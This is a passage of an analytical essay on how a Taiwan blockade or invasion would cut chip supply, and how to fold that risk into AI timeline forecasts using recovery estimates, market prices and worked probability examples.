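Published estimates of recovery time differ widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay on an online forum, cites one report's estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. It also cites a prediction that world processor output would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years".

The two estimates measure different things, because a company can match TSMC's technology without matching its volume. Wei says that a new plant takes two to three years to build, so few could be finished in 20 months. TSMC planned to spend $52–56 billion on equipment and construction in 2026, and he expected this to add almost nothing to supply that year, a little in 2027 and much more in 2028–29. The 20-month figure is therefore plausible only if rivals can use plants that already exist or are nearly finished.

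The 15-year prediction assumes that the world loses Taiwan's factories, specialised suppliers and engineers' know-how at once. It also predates volume production in Arizona. If many engineers escaped, or if a blockade ended with the plants intact, recovery would be far faster.

TSMC's record in Arizona suggests a timeline in between. The company announced its first plant there in 2020 and reached volume production in late 2024. By December 2022 it had begun building the second, which it expected to start production in 2026 (TSMC, 2022). That target slipped to 2028, then moved up to late 2027 because of demand from American customers, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). On that schedule, the second plant takes about five years from construction to production, with help from engineers in Taiwan and no war. A government emergency programme could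 move faster, but every company would be ordering the same machines at once.

Three to six years is a reasonable estimate of how long supply would take to return to its pre-war level after a destructive invasion. The low end matches Wei's construction time, and the high end allows for Arizona's delays and the loss of Taiwanese help. Plants already under construction would shorten the wait. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the third Arizona plant should start receiving equipment in September 2027. According to the City of Phoenix, Arizona should have about 30% of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometre and finer chips once the company has built all the plants it has announced. A disruption in 2032 would therefore probably cause a smaller loss of compute than one in 2027.

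Even after returning to its pre-war level, supply would be far below where it would have been without the war. If it had kept growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, it would have reached almost 16 times the pre-war level after three years. A forecaster who treats compute growth as merely paused during the recovery is assuming that new plants can quickly close this gap.

Suppose, optimistically, that in the second year of an invasion scenario, plants outside Taiwan deliver half as much compute as the world received in the year before the war. Installed compute would then be 1.4 times its pre-war level, compared with about 6 times without the war.

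### American and Chinese developers

The United States would enter a disruption with a large lead in AI compute. According to Epoch AI, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. China also depends on Taiwan for much of its compute. Smuggled chips alone made up roughly a third of China's total at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate, and TSMC makes most such chips.

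China's own production of AI compute is still small. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

In a rough calculation, a year of disruption would reduce the United States' lead in installed compute from 7.2 times China's to between 5.7 and 7.1 times. If the world's installed compute is 100 units at the start, the United States has 72 and China has 10. World supply over the previous year was about 60 units, of which Huawei contributed at most 2.4. If Huawei kept up that output and 5% of old chips were retired, China would have about 12 units a year later. After the same retirements, the United States would have 68 units with no new supply, or 85 if it received 15% of its planned supply.

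Other Chinese chipmakers would narrow the gap somewhat. Over several years the outcome would depend on which country expanded production faster, and American plants would start with better technology. China's economy as a whole would probably suffer more than America's. Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks, but that figure covers every industry that uses chips, so it does not measure lost AI compute.

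For individual developers, access to existing chips might matter more than the national total. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI notes in another analysis that much of the world's compute does not go to the leading AI laboratories. A laboratory that used 10% of the world's compute could double its share by renting another 10%, even if no new chips arrived. The largest training runs could therefore keep growing for a year or two while smaller companies and ordinary users lost access.

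### What prices say about lost supply

TSMC's share price is a poor guide to lost compute because it reflects decades of profits. In the earlier valuation example, a year's cash was worth only 4% of the share price. A four-month blockade that stopped shipments for almost eight months would remove 43% of the year's new compute, but it would cost shareholders less than 3% of the company's value if everything then returned to normal.

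Foreign shareholders could also lose everything if China took control of TSMC and kept the plants running. The chips would still exist, and some might reach American buyers as part of a settlement. The loss given disruption, *L*, should therefore never be used as the share of supply lost.

Comparing the share prices of several chip companies on the same day gives more information about supply. News that makes a blockade more likely should hurt TSMC and Nvidia, which would have little to sell. It should hurt Intel and Samsung less, or even help them, because customers would need their factories. Intel's share price alone is a weak signal because it also rises when Washington threatens tariffs on foreign chips. Such tariffs would hurt Samsung, so its share price helps separate the two explanations. If Intel and Samsung both rise relative to other technology shares while TSMC and Nvidia fall,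 investors are probably reacting to the risk of losing Taiwanese output.

The size of a share-price move reflects the change in expected profit, which can differ from the change in compute. Intel's shares might jump because it could charge twice as much for the same number of chips, which would add nothing to the world's compute. Nvidia could likewise recover some of its losses by raising prices on its remaining inventory. Akimitsu makes a related point that each input to an AI chip is a small part of the final cost, so the danger is losing the input altogether, and a modest price rise is weak evidence about that danger.

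Advance payments by chip buyers could be more informative, because they show what companies will pay to secure supply. But most such deals concern ordinary shortages. Nvidia's multi-year agreement with SK Hynix for HBM, for example, would not protect it against a loss of packaging in Taiwan. Paying to keep a second factory ready outside Taiwan would be closer to insurance. As an illustration, a designer that paid $200 million a year for a backup that would save $8 billion of profit in a disruption would break even at a yearly risk of 2.5%. The designer might also want a second supplier to strengthen its bargaining position with TSMC. Stratechery doubts that companies will pay much to insure against a war that may never come, and expects them to support Intel or Samsung only when ordinary shortages cost them enough.

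Rental prices come closest to measuring the value of compute itself. In 2026 Anthropic leased the whole Colossus 1 data centre from SpaceX for about $1.25 billion a month, according to Matsuoka. The site has more than 200,000 accelerators, so the rent is at most $6,250 a month per accelerator, or about $8.60 an hour, including power and buildings. One private deal is not enough to infer a war premium, because its price mainly reflects how badly the tenant needs compute now.

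Prices for future rentals would be better. The data company Silicon Data has published a daily index of H100 rental prices since 2025, and a busy futures market on such an index could reveal what traders expect. Suppose rents would rise to *k* times their normal level after a disruption. Then

*q* = (futures price / expected rent without a disruption − 1) / (*k* − 1)

If a disruption would triple rents and the futures price were 6% above the no-disruption forecast, *q* would be 3%. But a 10% error in that forecast would move *q* by about 5 percentage points, and rents on old chips are hard to forecast. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains that each new generation lowers what customers will pay for the previous one, and that data centres short of power may discard chips that still work. A disruption would remove the competition from new chips and make old ones valuable again.

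Unlike put options on TSMC, futures on compute would distinguish a blockade from a crash in AI spending, because a blockade would raise the price of renting compute and a crash would lower it.

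## Adding the risk to an AI timeline forecast

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of capability. A Taiwan disruption delays that date only if it happens first. For a forecaster who expects the milestone in about five years, a 3.0% yearly chance of a disruption therefore adds less than half a year to the median. Some published forecasts already include this risk, so adding it to them would count it twice.

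### What existing forecasts assume

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) included war explicitly in their forecast, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They multiplied ten probabilities to get a 0.4% chance that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. One of the ten was a 70% chance that no war would derail progress. That figure came from a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042, mostly because of Taiwan, and about a 75% chance that such a war would delay the milestone past the deadline.

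For Taiwan, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders relied partly on six forecasters with strong records, whose median forecast in July 2021 was a 14% chance of a conflict with at least 100 deaths within five years. That is 3.0% a year, the same as the combined estimate from prices, although a conflict of that size might not stop chip exports. They also noted that TSMC's shares traded at about 13 times earnings in May 2023, which could be consistent with a 50% chance of invasion if a "safe" multiple was 26. Assuming an 80% loss in share value, the share-price formula converts a 50% discount into a hazard rate of 6.7% a year, but nobody knows what the safe multiple was.

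Multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede this, but argue that each of their probabilities assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. The war factor has a different weakness because it treats a delay as a failure. A three-year delay makes AI miss a 2043 deadline only if it would otherwise have arrived in the three years before the deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected a late arrival, so 75% is defensible for them. They suggest that anyone who expects the milestone within five or ten years should substantially lower the chance of derailment, which would raise the war factor. For a forecaster who gives the milestone a constant rate of 15% a year, a 3% hazard rate and a three-year delay lower the chance of meeting a 20-year deadline from 95% to 94%, which is equivalent to a war factor of 99% rather than 70%.

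The forum essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* complains that most forecasters either ignore a conflict over Taiwan or assume that it would be about AI. It argues that China might act for older reasons, before its leaders pay much attention to AI. The essay accepts that a model can exclude such shocks, but asks forecasters to say so and to estimate how likely the shocks are. It also concedes that the argument is weaker for people who expect very advanced AI before 2030.

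One of its targets was the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes regular AI forecasts. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) has since clarified that the group's forecasts now assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier material had implied an allowance for non-technical slowdowns, but the three forecasters admit that they had not thought much about this and that some of them had assumed the opposite. A war that cuts off chips is a non-technical slowdown, so anyone who wants a forecast for the actual world has to add that risk.

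Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists chip supply among the most credible reasons for a departure from current trends. Its main projections assume those trends continue, so they also leave out a Taiwan disruption. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) considers an actual war but does not analyze its possible spread to other regions.

Metaculus, by contrast, normally asks when something will actually happen. Its forecasts should already include every cause of delay, so a reader should not add Taiwan risk to them. It is hard to know how much risk its users have allowed for. In May 2023 they gave a 29% chance of an invasion of Taiwan by 2030, according to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, but the people forecasting AI may not have had that number in mind. Metaculus could find out by asking a pair of conditional questions, one for the AI date with a disruption and one for the date without.

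### Mixing the two forecasts

The calculation has four steps.

1. Find out whether the AI forecast assumes no disruption. If it already covers every cause of delay, stop here.
2. Choose a hazard rate for each scenario that would cause a disruption, such as a long blockade or an invasion.
3. Attach a delay to each scenario.
4. Draw a milestone date from the AI forecast and a disruption date from the hazard rate. If the disruption comes first, add the delay to the milestone date. Repeat this several thousand times, and the results form the new forecast.

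With one scenario and a fixed delay, a formula can replace the random draws. Let *F*(*t*) be the original chance of reaching the milestone within *t* years, *f*(*u*) the original probability density at year *u*, and *D* the delay. For *t* longer than *D*,

new chance by year *t* = *F*(*t* − *D*) + ∫ *f*(*u*) × e^(−*hu*) d*u*, with *u* running from *t* − *D* to *t*

The first term covers milestones due early enough to meet the deadline even if delayed. The integral covers those due in the last *D* years before the deadline, which meet it only if no disruption happens first. The formula allows for at most one disruption.

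Suppose the milestone arrives at a constant rate of 15% a year, a disruption arrives at a constant rate of 3% a year, and a disruption stops all progress for three years. Both rates are continuous, so the chance of reaching the milestone in the first year is 13.9% if there is no disruption. The probability that the disruption comes first is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.15), or 17%.

For a ten-year deadline, the first term is 1 − e^(−0.15 × 7), or 65.0%. The integral is (0.15 / 0.18) × (e^(−0.18 × 7) − e^(−0.18 × 10)), or 9.9%. Their sum, 74.9%, is the new chance of reaching the milestone within ten years. A 17% chance of losing three years adds half a year to the mean wait.

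| | Without disruption risk | With disruption risk |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait | 4.6 years | 5.0 years |
| Mean wait | 6.7 years | 7.2 years |
| Chance of waiting more than ten years | 22% | 25% |

The same method works on a published forecast. Halstead gives a 60% chance of an "Automated Coder" by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. This is an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. If the rate of reaching the milestone is constant within each of the two periods, the example's hazard rate and delay lower these chances to about 58% and 78%. This correction of about two points is much smaller than the roughly ten points Halstead had already taken off the model's output at each date because that output felt too confident.

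It is also smaller than ordinary revisions to forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the previous forecast.

### How long a delay to attach

Estimating how long a loss of chips would delay AI progress requires a theory of how that progress depends on compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) offers a simple one. It uses the "time horizon" measured by the research organisation METR, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months, while the compute used for AI research also grew at a steady rate.

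In Whitfill and colleagues' model, better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute. Slower compute growth therefore slows algorithmic progress, and halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. As a partial check, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The time horizon rose with training compute roughly as the theory predicts, although it levelled off somewhat at the high end. Two families are not much evidence, and they do not regard the test as decisive.

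If progress follows compute in this way, the delay is the time that compute would normally take to grow from its actual level to the level it should have reached:

delay = ln(normal compute / actual compute) / ln(normal yearly growth factor)

After a year-long blockade, the world would have 1.2 times its starting compute, instead of 2.45 times without the blockade. The delay would be ln(2.45 / 1.2) / ln(2.45), or 0.8 years. A four-month blockade that ruined partly finished chips would cause a delay of about four months by the end of the year. If supply then returned to its old growth path, the delay would shrink to six or seven weeks a year later, because the missing chips would be a smaller share of a larger total. In the invasion scenario with some early recovery, the delay would be 1.6 years at the two-year mark and still growing.

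A three-year stall is therefore reasonable for an invasion but too long for most blockades. For example, the 3% hazard rate could be split into 1% for short blockades with a half-year delay, 1% for long blockades with a one-year delay, and 1% for invasions with a four-year delay. With that split, the median wait is 4.8 years, the mean is 7.0 years, and the chance of waiting over ten years is 24%. All three are slightly lower than in the worked example.

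Unlike a temporary stall, a permanent slowdown causes longer delays for more distant milestones. If the growth rate fell by a quarter and never recovered, a milestone four years away would take 5.3 years and one eight years away would take 10.7. Whitfill and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced the historical compute trend with OpenAI's own spending projections, which slow down after about 2028. In their forecast, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay is seven years for 80% reliability, which takes longer to reach. Forecasters who doubt that Taiwan's output would ever be fully replaced should lower the growth rate as well as adding a stall.

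### Sensitivity to each input

The table changes one part of the worked example at a time. Where the milestone rate changes, the figures without disruption risk are in brackets.

| Case | Chance that the disruption comes first | Median wait (years) | Mean wait (years) | Chance of waiting over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 17% | 5.0 | 7.2 | 25% |
| Hazard rate of 1.5% | 9% | 4.8 | 6.9 | 24% |
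| Hazard rate of 6.5% | 30% | 5.4 | 7.6 | 28% |
| One-year stall | 17% | 4.7 | 6.8 | 23% |
| Six-year stall | 17% | 5.1 | 7.7 | 28% |
| Half-speed progress for three years | 17% | 4.8 | 6.9 | 24% |
| Half-speed progress for six years | 17% | 4.8 | 7.1 | 25% |
| Milestone rate of 30% | 9% | 2.4 (2.3) | 3.6 (3.3) | 7% (5%) |
| Milestone rate of 7.5% | 29% | 10.0 (9.2) | 14.2 (13.3) | 50% (47%) |

The median wait depends far more on the milestone rate than on any assumption about Taiwan. Doubling the milestone rate roughly halves the median, whereas moving the hazard rate from one end of its estimated range to the other changes it by 0.6 years. Shorter timelines also reduce the correction for Taiwan risk, since China has less time to act before the milestone is reached. At a milestone rate of 30%, which is close to Halstead's forecast up to 2030, the correction moves the median by little more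 than a month.

The length of the stall hardly affects the median wait. Even if a disruption stopped AI progress permanently, the median would be only 5.1 years, because in most cases AI reaches the milestone before any disruption occurs. But the chance of waiting more than ten years would rise to 30%, so the Taiwan risk matters mainly to people who need to know how long the wait might be.

### Whether AI progress makes a war more likely

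The calculation assumes that the hazard rate does not depend on AI. But a country that sees a rival approaching a decisive technology has a reason to strike first. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares this situation to the years when one power had nuclear weapons and another was about to get them. China's weak position in chips strengthens the motive. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output of AI compute to fall further behind Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. In the fictional scenario *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, China invades a year or two early because it is losing the race for compute.

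Allyn-Feuer and Sanders included this effect. They leaned towards a chance of about 30% for a Chinese attack on Taiwan and 10% for a global war, then raised the combined figure substantially, to 40%, for a world on course for transformative AI. AI 2027, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, reports that Taiwan is sometimes invaded in the role-playing exercises its writers run, and that a few of these end in a world war. The exercises are weak evidence, because participants in an exercise about AI are likely to make AI the reason for whatever happens.

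There are also reasons to expect a small effect. China gets much of its own compute from chips made in Taiwan, so destroying the plants would hurt Chinese developers too. Its leaders would also have to believe that AI is decisive, and there is little sign that they do. AI 2027 predicted that by mid-2026 the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects and make compute a top priority. Lifland and colleagues judged in August 2026 that this had not happened.

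If the link is real, short timelines offer less protection. With a milestone rate of 30% and a hazard rate of 3%, a disruption comes before the milestone 9% of the time. If AI progress that fast also doubled the hazard rate to 6%, this would rise to 17%, the same as in the worked example. A forecaster who takes the link seriously can use a higher hazard rate in the fast scenarios and a lower one in the slow scenarios. The prices of the invasion contracts already reflect traders' beliefs about AI and Chinese policy up to the end of 2027, so an extra allowance belongs only in later years.

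### How AI demand can hide the Taiwan discount

TSMC's share price rises when investors expect more spending on AI, and this can hide a growing fear of war. Suppose the conflict-free value of a share rises from $100 to $160 while the Taiwan discount doubles from 10% to 20%. The price would still rise 42%, from $90 to $128, and an observer might conclude that investors had stopped worrying about China.

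The earlier estimates used earnings multiples because dividing the price by expected earnings removes part of the problem. But those multiples cover only the next year's profit. If investors also expect faster growth after that, the gap between the required return and growth shrinks. Narrowing that gap from 4% to 2% lowers the hazard rate implied by a 15% discount from 0.9% to 0.5% a year.

People who expect AI to advance quickly are more likely to make the opposite mistake. Suppose such a forecaster thinks that, leaving war aside, TSMC would be worth twice what other investors think. If the market's own discount is 15%, the forecaster sees a discount of 57.5%, and the formula gives a hazard rate of 10% a year. Almost all of that rate comes from the forecaster's disagreement with other investors about AI. The forecaster has to measure the discount against a value based on investors' expectations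 of AI demand, even if those expectations seem far too low.

Neither mistake affects the invasion contract, which already carries most of the weight.

### Forecasts built on market expectations

Many AI forecasts take their compute projections from companies and investors, who may already have allowed for a war. For example, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated growth in chip production partly from TSMC's forecast that demand for AI servers would grow 50% a year and investors' expectations about TSMC's profit margins. *AI in 2030* compares its projections with company valuations and planned investment. Halstead has become more optimistic about compute since December 2025 because expected spending on data centres has risen.

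If those expectations are averages over every possible future, including a war, adding a disruption counts that risk twice. However, company guidance and analysts' forecasts usually describe the most likely future, and so include no allowance for a war. Morningstar's base case for TSMC, for example, assumed no military incursion.

The error from double counting is small either way. At a 3% annual hazard rate, the chance that a disruption has started within the previous three years is at most 8.6%. If a disruption removed 85% of compute, average compute across all futures would be about 7% lower than in a forecast without a disruption. Compute that grows 2.5 times a year grows by about 7% in a month, so double counting would shift the forecast by about a month.

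Adding the risk to a forecast that already covers every cause of delay is a bigger mistake, because it applies the whole correction twice. A margin for "unknown unknowns" can also lead to double counting. A forecaster who has widened a distribution to allow for wars, regulation and recessions should either remove the allowance for war or skip the mixture.

### Research and state spending during a shortage

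Better algorithms could soften a chip shortage by getting more out of the remaining chips. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress has been equivalent to about 3.5 times more training compute each year. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, a forum post that simulates an invasion, quotes AI 2027's estimate that about half of past AI progress came from algorithms. If algorithmic progress continued at full speed while compute stood still, AI progress would run at half speed for three years instead of stalling, and the median wait would be 4.8 years rather than 5.0.

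AI systems that do research might add to this. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) points out that a developer with a vast amount of AI labour could move to research that needs fewer experiments. Developers could also give their largest models a bigger share of existing chips, since a single leading training run uses only about 2.5% of the world's installed AI compute while it runs, according to *AI in 2030*.

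The main objection is that algorithmic progress may depend on compute. In Whitfill and colleagues' model it depends on compute entirely, and when the supply of compute for experiments slows, algorithmic progress slows within months. The model excludes the possibility that AI systems that do research could speed up their own improvement without more hardware, which people who expect a rapid takeoff believe will happen. But these systems also run on chips, so a shortage would limit how many of them a developer could use. Adding more of them may not help much either. Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, summarizing a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, explains that progress could be capped by how well millions of virtual researchers can divide their work and recombine the results.

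A reasonable compromise is to assume that progress stops for milestones that need much larger models and continues at half speed for milestones that today's chips could probably support. The half-speed assumption becomes more plausible as AI gets closer to the milestone.

War could also speed up AI by leading governments to fund it. A government might merge its country's AI companies and give their chips to the strongest one. In the simulated invasion, this immediately gives the leading American developer 2.5 times as much compute. The simulation assumes that the developer's compute would normally grow about 3.4 times a year, so the merger is worth nine months of growth. That would offset most of the delay from a year-long blockade, but a merger can happen only once. The post models progress both as proportional to compute and as proportional to its square root, in which case a developer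 with a quarter of the compute works half as fast.

But a merged project gets its chips from other developers, and new government-funded factories would mostly open after the first two or three years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders add that governments could take compute and chips for the war, and that losing researchers to the draft, evacuation or death could set AI back by years. The forum essay on Taiwan war timelines predicts that rival powers might attack each other's data centres and chip plants if they came to see AI as decisive during a war. So the case for a net acceleration is weak for an invasion and stronger for a blockade that frightens governments without starting a wider war.

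### When to revise the forecast

For values close to those in the worked example, raising the hazard rate by one percentage point adds about six weeks to the median wait and slightly less than one percentage point to the chance of waiting more than ten years. The forecast therefore isn't worth revising when price changes move the estimated hazard rate by less than a point.

The most useful price to watch is Polymarket's contract on an invasion by the end of 2027. The benchmark is the falling path the price would follow if traders' view of the risk had not changed since July. That path runs from 10 cents in early December 2026 to about 8 cents at the start of March 2027 and 5.5 cents at the start of June. In December, a price three cents above the path raises the combined hazard rate by about one point. By June, a gap of a cent and a half would raise it by the same amount, because less time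 remains. A gap should count only if it lasts at least a week, with real trading.

TSMC's shares would have to move much further. They get a quarter of the weight and the same correction for the risk premium, so raising the combined rate by one point would take a fall of almost 40% caused only by a lasting fear of conflict. Smaller falls can confirm a move in the contract but don't justify a revision by themselves.

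A jump to 50% or more in contracts with deadlines only days away justifies a larger change to the forecast, because the predicted event followed about 45% of such readings in Fan and colleagues' study. If two-thirds of the Chinese actions predicted this way became disruptions, the chance of an immediate disruption would be 30%. Adding this to the worked example raises the median wait from 5.0 to 5.9 years.

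| Price change | Response |
|---|---|
| The end-2027 invasion contract stays three cents from its expected path for a week (December 2026) | Change the hazard rate by about one point and the median by about six weeks |
| Contracts imply at least a 50% chance of a blockade or invasion within a week | Add a separate chance of an immediate disruption, and expect the median to move by up to a year |
| TSMC and Nvidia fall while Intel and Samsung rise, and the Taiwan dollar weakens | Check the invasion contract, and revise only if it has moved too |
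| China's one-year CDS spread rises above its five-year spread | Check the invasion contract and news from the Taiwan Strait |
| Chip shares fall around the world, or TSMC's implied volatility jumps | Leave the hazard rate alone, but check whether the AI forecast needs revising |
| The ADR premium changes | Ignore it |
| The invasion contract falls along its expected path | Ignore it |
| Gas prices rise because of a conflict elsewhere | Ignore it unless Taiwan faces an actual shortage |

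The last row follows from how little TSMC spends on power. Its 2024 electricity bill was about $3 billion, under 3% of revenue, and Epoch AI estimates that power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten chip plants.

A chip slump can still affect the forecast through the milestone rate. If investors cut spending on data centres, compute will grow more slowly even if China does nothing, and the forecaster should lower the rate. Lowering it from 15% to 14% adds about four months to the median wait, as much as the entire Taiwan correction.

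The forecaster should use news about factories to update the expected delay, not the hazard rate. Once TSMC's advanced-packaging plant in Arizona is running, the same blockade would cause a shorter delay. If a disruption begins, the hazard rate no longer matters, and the forecaster should add the expected delay to every date in the original forecast. With a three-year delay, the median wait in the example becomes 7.6 years from the day exports stop.
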